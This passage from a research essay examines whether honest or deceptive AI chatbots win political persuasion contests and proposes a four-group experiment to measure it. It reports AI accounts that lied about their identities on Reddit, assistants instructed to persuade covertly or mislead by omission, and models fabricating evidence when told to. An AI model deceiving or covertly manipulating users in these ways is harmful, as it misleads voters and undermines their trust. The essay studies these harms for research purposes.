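The experiment also did not compare covert advocacy with an equivalent honest version. The control group's assistant made no case about basic income, so the main comparison is between covert advocacy and no advocacy. The difference between the covert and open groups doesn't isolate the effect of concealment, because the open conversation was also longer, more recent and certain to happen. In the UK experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, a chatbot's effect fell by half when a label revealed its purpose and instructions. Concealment probably makes each argument more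 persuasive, but it also limits how often and how long an assistant can argue.

The social media pilot comes closer to testing deceptive content. The one-sided assistant was told not to volunteer any harms and to search for sources that supported the benefits, which is an instruction to mislead by selecting true information. Its users became less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, and a small difference was still detectable eight weeks after the instruction ended. But they were not significantly less likely to support banning under-16s from social media, the only policy question. Some of these users may even have ended up better informed, because the balanced assistant's instructions described the research as mixed. The balanced assistant did not take a side, so it was not an honest persuader.

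### Reach, attention and the choice of assistant

Outside a survey, a less persuasive chatbot can have more influence than a more persuasive one if more people talk to it. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used chatbots to canvass voters by text message. Only 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

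Suppose two rival campaigns each text 100,000 voters and, at that response rate, get 1,700 replies. If the honest chatbot persuades 10 percent of the people who reply, it gains 170 votes. If lying raises the success rate to 12 percent, the deceptive chatbot gains 204. The honest campaign would gain more by doubling its reply rate, which would bring it 340 votes, than by lying. Very few voters would answer both chatbots, so the advantage that the correct side had in AI debates would seldom apply.

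The cost of reaching an audience also reduces AI's advantage over older methods. Simon cites an estimate that, with that cost included, a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for traditional methods.

Many people already use general-purpose assistants, but rarely for politics. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that politics made up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude, close to the share for home furnishing, and that only 3 percent of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. The share of political conversations rose by about 20 percent in states with primaries in May, so opportunities to persuade are more common around elections, when persuasion matters most.

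Covert persuasion could also drive users away. People in the covert group were slightly more likely than those in the control group to feel that the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Their use did not fall detectably during the experiment, but they earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. A company might lose more users if they could switch to a rival for free.

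This would favour honest assistants if people objected to manipulation itself. But they may just dislike being contradicted, since the covert assistant always argued against their views. The good ratings for the bunking AI suggest that a deceptive assistant might keep its users if it told them what they wanted to hear. Such an assistant would be better at hardening its users' opinions than at winning over opponents.

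### Missing effects and wrong answers in the 2026 midterms

Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion worked outside the laboratory as it does in experiments, its effects should be visible by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the midterms, about 90 percent of it by Republicans. If the advertisements had caused a late swing towards Republicans, the party should have done better than the polls predicted, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points. Foreign influence campaigns that used ChatGPT have also had little success. None of the five in OpenAI's first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such a campaign spreads.

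These are reasons to doubt that AI persuasion had a huge effect, but they are weak evidence against a modest one. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, such as pollsters misjudging who will vote, and Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. An AI-generated advertisement is also very different from a conversation. Even with random assignment, Velez and colleagues could not distinguish a one-point change in votes from zero, as their interval ran from 1.6 points in the opposite direction to 3.7 points in the intended direction. An effect of that size could still decide a close race, but election results would be far less likely than an experiment to reveal it.

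Covert persuasion is also hard to count unless someone exposes it. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, broadly agrees that AI has had less influence in the world than in experiments, but describes an exception. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite others to change them. The accounts were more persuasive than about 98 percent of the forum's users. They also lied about who they were, posing for example as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, but it is unknown how much the lies helped. The accounts didn't face the covert assistant's main obstacle, because the forum's members had asked for arguments.

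Voters who ask a chatbot about an election have also chosen to listen. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) interviewed a voter who turned to AI because he had no time for his usual research, and then urged others on TikTok to do the same. In an October Pew Research Center survey, only 8 percent of voters had used a chatbot to look up election information (cited in Wilkins, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*).

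Many of the answers they received were probably wrong. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported that 13.9 percent of chatbots' answers about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date, and that 5.9 percent could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Accuracy depended more on the assistant than on the question. One in three of Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated, compared with one in ten of ChatGPT's. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive in the test, but the testers said they had compared the two ways of accessing Claude and found similar results.

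Nobody had told these chatbots to mislead anyone, so the reports are evidence of error rather than deceptive persuasion. A wrong deadline can make someone miss their chance to vote without changing which candidate they prefer. The chatbots did sometimes give voting advice, however. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) describes a test by the broadcaster NPR in which five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, four of them listed candidates who matched the preferences of an invented liberal or conservative voter.

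Chatbot errors matter more to a contest between campaigns if voters use chatbots to check what the campaigns say. In a poll reported by the newsletter Anchor Change, 43 percent of voters who had used AI for political information, or might do so, said they would use it to check claims. Huo reported that the chatbots in NPR's earlier test of foreign propaganda debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time, which would help an honest campaign but still let many falsehoods through.

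A deceptive campaign can also try to influence what chatbots tell voters. Bot Mutiny reports that campaigns and influence operations now write online material for chatbots to repeat. When Gardner's researchers asked about attacks on Democratic candidates, reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18 to 4 percent of the sources cited, while partisan outlets rose only to 8.3 percent. A false claim that entered an answer this way would reach a voter who had raised the subject, and an audit of the assistant would find no hidden instruction. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that biased sources could have a larger effect than the few sentences their own assistant covertly added.

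## How a direct political experiment could be designed and what it could show

No published experiment appears to have let the same voter hear an honest and a deceptive AI on one political issue, and the closest political experiments presented only one side of each issue. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI that fact-checked claims of fraud in the 2020 US election, with 1,802 Republicans who believed the claims. The AI lowered their confidence more than a control conversation or a bare statement that the claim was wrong, but no second AI defended the claims. Chen and colleagues' chatbots argued only for lower tuition fees for illegal immigrants and only against a higher minimum wage, so the experiment could not compare the two sides of either issue.

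An experiment with four groups could test the contest directly.

### Four groups and a formula

Researchers would randomly assign voters to hear neither AI, the honest one, the deceptive one, or both. Afterwards, everyone would rate a policy from 0 to 100, scored so that a higher number is closer to the honest AI's side. The average rating in each group is then:

Y = a + hH − dD + cHD

H is 1 for people who hear the honest AI and 0 for everyone else, and D is the same for the deceptive AI. People who hear neither AI give an average rating of a. When people hear only one AI, the honest one raises the average by h points and the deceptive one lowers it by d points. HD equals 1 only for people who hear both, so c applies only to them.

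| Group | H | D | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | a |
| Honest only | 1 | 0 | a + h |
| Deceptive only | 0 | 1 | a − d |
| Both | 1 | 1 | a + h − d + c |

Hearing both AIs, compared with hearing neither, therefore changes opinion by h − d + c.

The quantity c is the effect on a voter of hearing both AIs, minus the sum of their separate effects. It is positive if competition helps the honest side, for example because the honest AI exposes an invented statistic, and negative if competition helps the deceptive side, perhaps because voters believe a false accusation against the honest AI.

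Even if c is zero, each AI may have changed how much the other moved opinion. Suppose each would move opinion by 10 points alone, in opposite directions, but only by 5 when the voter also hears the other. The effects cancel out either way, so c is zero. To detect this, researchers could ask a random half of the participants for an extra rating between the two conversations and check whether the deceptive AI moves people less after an honest conversation than it does alone.

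### A forecast from the conspiracy-theory studies

Published experiments offer rough values for h and d. In the conspiracy-theory studies by Costello and colleagues, a truthful AI arguing against the theories lowered belief in them by 10.98 points, and an AI arguing for them and free to lie raised it by 11.9 points. If the effects simply add up, hearing both would change opinion by 10.98 − 11.9, or about −0.9 points, slightly toward the theories.

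A voter who would otherwise be at 50 would finish at about 49. The same voter would finish at 54 if c were 5 and at 44 if c were −5. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on c, which those studies did not measure because nobody heard the two AIs compete.

The values of h and d are also rough. On a question like the minimum wage, the honest AI would not have the advantage of defending a true conclusion.

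The COVID-19 debates run by Rahman and colleagues give a rough idea of c on a different scale, the percentage of judges with the right answer. A single adviser raised this percentage by about 22 points when it was right and lowered it by about 24 when it was wrong. These effects sum to a loss of about 2 points, but judges who heard both sides improved by 7, which implies a c of about 8 or 9. It would probably be smaller in political experiments, because these debates had right answers and hand-picked judges.

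### How many participants it would take

Researchers would estimate c from the four group averages:

c = both − honest only − deceptive only + neither

If ratings within a group have a standard deviation of σ and each group has n people, the variance of each group's average is σ²/n. The four variances add up to 4σ²/n, so the standard error of c is 2σ/√n.

For an 80 percent chance of detecting c with a 5 percent two-sided test, c must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.960 for the test plus 0.842 for the power). Rearranging gives the number of people per group:

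n = 4σ² × (1.960 + 0.842)² / c²

With a standard deviation of 20, the top line is 4 × 400 × 7.85 = 12,560.

| True value of c | Calculation | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 12,560 / 25 | About 500 | About 2,000 |
| 2 points | 12,560 / 4 | About 3,140 | About 12,560 |

A standard deviation of 20 is a reasonable assumption because the confidence intervals that Costello and colleagues report for the two borrowed effects imply standard deviations of about 16 and 24. A standard deviation of 25 would raise the required sample sizes to about 785 and 4,900 per group.

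Finding out which AI wins takes fewer people, because researchers need only compare the group that heard both AIs with the group that heard neither. That comparison has half the variance, so about 250 people per group could detect a 5-point win and 1,570 a 2-point win. The groups that heard only one AI are still needed to explain the result. Without them, researchers couldn't tell whether the honest AI won because it exposed its opponent's lies or because it was more persuasive to begin with.

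The larger experiment would be expensive but feasible, since Hackenburg and colleagues recruited almost 77,000 participants. Researchers could save money by having each person discuss several issues. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* used this approach to collect 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. But someone who catches an AI lying about hospitals may distrust a later AI's claims about taxes, so the main analysis should use only each person's first issue.

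### What earlier research suggests about competing messages

Political scientists studied competing messages long before chatbots, mostly in research on framing. To frame an issue is to present it in terms of one consideration. For example, a newspaper might frame a hate group's request to hold a rally as a question of either free speech or public safety.

In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault objected that most framing experiments gave each person only one side, unlike real politics. When they presented opposing frames together, people tended to choose the position that matched their existing values. If voters respond to chatbots the same way, hearing opposing chatbots could reduce the influence of each. The side with more sympathisers in the sample might also do better for reasons unrelated to honesty.

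For *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman had people rate how effective, or strong, various frames were, then tested combinations of them in debates about a hate group's rally and a proposal to limit urban growth. Two strong opposing frames roughly cancelled out. A strong frame usually beat a weak one, and a weak frame could even push people towards the other side. The strength of a frame mattered more than how often people heard it.

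These results do not necessarily favour an honest chatbot, because lies can make strong arguments. In *Framing Theory*, a review from the same year, Chong and Druckman warned that strong frames can rest on exaggerations and outright lies. A well-chosen invented statistic might therefore be the strongest argument in the conversation. Their experiments suggest that c could be close to zero when both arguments sound equally strong. But the experiments did not vary whether the messages were true, so we cannot use them to predict what happens when one side lies.

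### Whether opposing chatbots would cancel out

The finding on strong frames gives some support to the reassuring argument that chatbots on both sides of an election will cancel each other out. For average opinion to stay the same, though, the two sides' chatbots would have to be about equally persuasive and reach similar numbers of voters.

Campaigns may not be that evenly matched. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* warns that a campaign with the most capable AI could beat a rival that has a stronger case. Many voters would also hear from only one chatbot, so nothing would cancel its effect on them.

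An experiment that measured only support for a policy could miss the harm done by a deceptive chatbot if an honest one cancelled out its effect on support. Suppose a deceptive chatbot convinces a voter that a hospital reform caused 400 deaths, and an honest one persuades the same voter that the reform cut waiting times. The voter's support for the reform may end up where it began, but the voter now believes in 400 deaths that never happened.

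### Separating honesty from party

If the honest chatbot always argued for the left and the deceptive one for the right, researchers couldn't tell whether honesty or politics caused the result. They should therefore randomly choose which side the honest chatbot argues for with each participant. They would also randomly label one side "honest" for each participant who hears neither chatbot, so that every rating can be scored by how much it favors the "honest" side.

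A model may argue less accurately for one side without being told to, as the election chatbots did for right-leaning candidates. Randomly assigning sides would keep this bias from always hurting the same kind of AI, though it would not remove the bias. The honest and deceptive AIs should also use the same model, with the same web access and message length limits.

Researchers can randomise honesty in this way only if both sides have a reasonable case. The main experiment should therefore use policy questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, and treat factual questions separately.

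The experiment should also cover many policies, because one unusual issue could decide the result. It could follow Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, who chose four policy positions from each of 15 areas, including at least one that leaned towards Labour and one towards the Conservatives. They deliberately picked issues on which earlier chatbots had been persuasive. That makes differences easier to detect, but the effects are probably larger than on a typical issue.

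People who hear both AIs would also spend twice as long talking about politics as people who hear one. To keep this from affecting the comparison, everyone should have two conversations, with a neutral chat about something like cooking replacing each AI they don't hear.

### Honest against honest

A fifth group should hear two honest AIs argue opposite sides. The four-group design shows how an honest AI does against a deceptive one, but a campaign deciding whether to lie also needs to know whether lying would work better than honesty against an honest opponent.

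Suppose an honest chatbot argues for a carbon tax. Average support is 52 when its opponent is also honest and 48 when its opponent lies. The opponent has gained 4 points by lying. If support is 52 in both cases, the opponent took the risk of lying and gained no advantage.

Researchers could also add a group that hears two deceptive AIs. If lying were more persuasive than honesty against both honest and deceptive opponents, each campaign would have a reason to lie whatever its rival did, unless it feared damage to its reputation.

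### Order and right of reply

The most realistic starting point is for each voter to have two private conversations, one with each AI, in random order. Neither AI could read the other's messages, but the second could respond to anything the voter repeated. For example, a voter might ask the honest AI about the 400 deaths, and it could explain that they never happened.

A second version could let the later AI read the earlier conversation, and a third could put both AIs in one debate. Comparing the versions would show how much the honest AI depends on having access to what its opponent said. If it won only when it could read the other conversation, the result would offer little reassurance to an honest campaign, because the campaign would rarely be able to do that.

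Both the honest and the deceptive AI should have full conversations with participants. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than 200-word messages written by the same models. An experiment that used an honest leaflet to counter a deceptive chatbot would therefore put the honest side at a disadvantage.

The time between conversations could matter too. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that opposing messages cancelled out when people received them together. When the messages came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. Ideally, some participants would therefore hear the second AI a week after the first. This would make the test more like a campaign, but some people would drop out and others would believe a lie for a week.

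### Checking whether the AIs were honest

The fact-checkers should not know which AI had permission to deceive, and they should finish before anyone analyses the persuasion results. The automated system used by Costello and colleagues is a good starting point. It discards opinions, truisms and vague statements, and rates only claims specific enough to check. Professional fact-checkers should then check a sample, and people from both parties should review the disputed verdicts. Some claims will remain disputed, and researchers should count them separately rather than as lies.

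A fair test also needs a clear difference in accuracy, which the fabrication test with Llama did not achieve. Newer models seem more likely to fabricate claims. When Costello and colleagues let three of them invent evidence for conspiracy theories, 41 percent of the supporting claims from Claude Opus 4.6 were false, compared with 82 percent from Grok 4 and 89 percent from Gemini 3 Pro. These shares may be lower on policy questions, where there is more true evidence to use, so researchers should run a pilot first.

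The honest AI's instructions must also rule out paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. The AI should mention any fact that would change a reasonable person's conclusion, even if the fact weakens its case. Experts could check this by reading whole conversations and listing important omissions. Researchers could also quiz participants on the overall picture, for example by asking whether most households gained from a tax cut. If people do worse on the quiz after hearing only true claims, the AI has probably misled them.

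Another useful group would hear from an AI that is allowed to mislead but not to say anything false. If it persuaded people as well as the lying AI did, fact-checking individual claims would give voters little protection.

The AI may also refuse to deceive. In the conspiracy-theory studies, GPT-5.2 argued for the theory in only 21 percent of the conversations in which researchers told it to. Excluding refusals could make the groups incomparable, because the remaining conversations may concern the issues that are easiest to lie about. The main analysis should therefore keep all participants in their original groups and report the compliance rate alongside the result. If a deceptive AI complied 80 percent of the time and had no effect when it refused, a true effect of 10 points would be measured as 8.

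### Outcomes and delay

Participants should answer questions about specific facts, the policy, how they would vote and what they would share with others, because the effects on these may differ. In the fourth conspiracy-theory study, debunking cut the proportion of people willing to post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points and raised the proportion willing to post against it by 22.2 points. Promoting the theory raised the proportion willing to post in its favour by no more than about 9 points, although most of the models were roughly as good at increasing belief as at reducing it. An honest chatbot could therefore change opinions only as much as a deceptive one but have a larger effect on what voters tell their friends.

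Measuring votes takes more participants than measuring ratings. On a yes-or-no question with an even split, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so detecting a c of 5 points takes about 3,140 people per group. The effects may also be small. Myers and Rosenbluth (2025) report in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* that the election chatbots won over about one in ten voters in Canada and Poland and one in 25 in the United States.

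Measuring the effect a month later would require even more people. In the UK policy experiments, about 40 percent of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If c faded at the same rate, 5 points would shrink to 2, and researchers would need about 3,140 people in each group to answer the follow-up survey. At the 84 percent response rate of the US election study, they would need to recruit about 3,740 per group, or 15,000 in total. Lies might fade faster or more slowly than honest arguments, so c could also grow over time or change direction.

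### Deceiving voters and debriefing them

The experiment would have an AI lie to some voters about politics. The studies by Costello and colleagues, which MIT's research ethics committee classed as exempt from full review, set a precedent. Their consent form warned participants that information in the study might be inaccurate, and a second AI corrected the lies afterwards.

A political experiment also risks changing someone's vote through a false belief. Choosing at random which side lies makes the study unlikely to favour one party overall, but it does not help a voter who acts on a lie. The study should therefore take place well away from an election and use policies that are not on a ballot. The deceptive AI should be free to invent a statistic about rent control, for example, but not a crime by a real candidate or a false election date.

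Better warnings protect participants but change what the experiment measures. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people a chatbot's purpose and instructions, its persuasive effect fell by half. If a detailed consent form also halved c, from 5 points to 2.5, the experiment would need about 2,000 people per group instead of 500. A reasonable compromise is to warn participants that some information may be false and explain the details afterwards, though they would still be accepting a risk they cannot fully judge in advance.

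The hardest conflict is between debriefing participants promptly and measuring lasting effects. If researchers correct the lies straight away, a survey a month later measures the combined effect of the lies and the correction. If they wait a month, participants may repeat the lies to friends who won't be debriefed.

A cleaner estimate doesn't justify leaving political lies uncorrected for a month. It would be better to correct the lies at once and use the later survey to check that the correction lasted. Researchers could still use the group that heard two honest AIs to measure how long the effects of honest arguments last.

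Researchers would also need a plan for participants who close the browser before seeing the correction, such as emailing it to them. The debriefing should make clear which AI was honest, because a vague warning that "the AI may have lied" could make people reject accurate information too.

### What the experiment would leave out

The design gives both AIs equal access to the voter, whereas real campaigns have unequal budgets. Across a whole electorate, the average change in opinion would be:

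(share hearing only the honest AI × h) − (share hearing only the deceptive AI × d) + (share hearing both × (h − d + c))

Suppose h and d are both 10 and c is 5, which is a large advantage for honesty. The honest campaign alone reaches 2 percent of voters, the deceptive campaign alone reaches 4 percent, and 0.1 percent hear both. The average change is 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.005, or about 0.2 points towards the deceptive side. The honest AI wins among voters who hear both, but there are too few of them to change the average much.

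More voters may hear both sides as AI outreach gets cheaper. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of US campaigns use chatbots to text voters, and that the chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day.

A single session also cannot show how a reputation develops. If journalists caught a campaign's chatbot lying, voters might distrust everything it said afterwards, or its supporters might dismiss the story as biased. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* argues that an AI company would have to persuade people openly to have much influence, which could lead to regulation or a consumer backlash. An experiment lasting several weeks, with fact-checks between conversations, could test some of these reactions.

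Finally, paid participants have to talk with whichever AI the researchers assign, but voters can ignore both the honest and the deceptive one. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University, told Myers and Rosenbluth that it will be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots" outside experiments. Those who do engage may also be unusually easy to persuade. Costello and colleagues found that people with more trust in AI changed their beliefs more readily in either direction, while frequent AI users were harder to persuade.

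Researchers could let a random group of participants choose which chatbot to talk to, or talk to neither. If most people chose the one that already agreed with them, few would hear a correction from the other side, even if corrections worked well on those who heard them.
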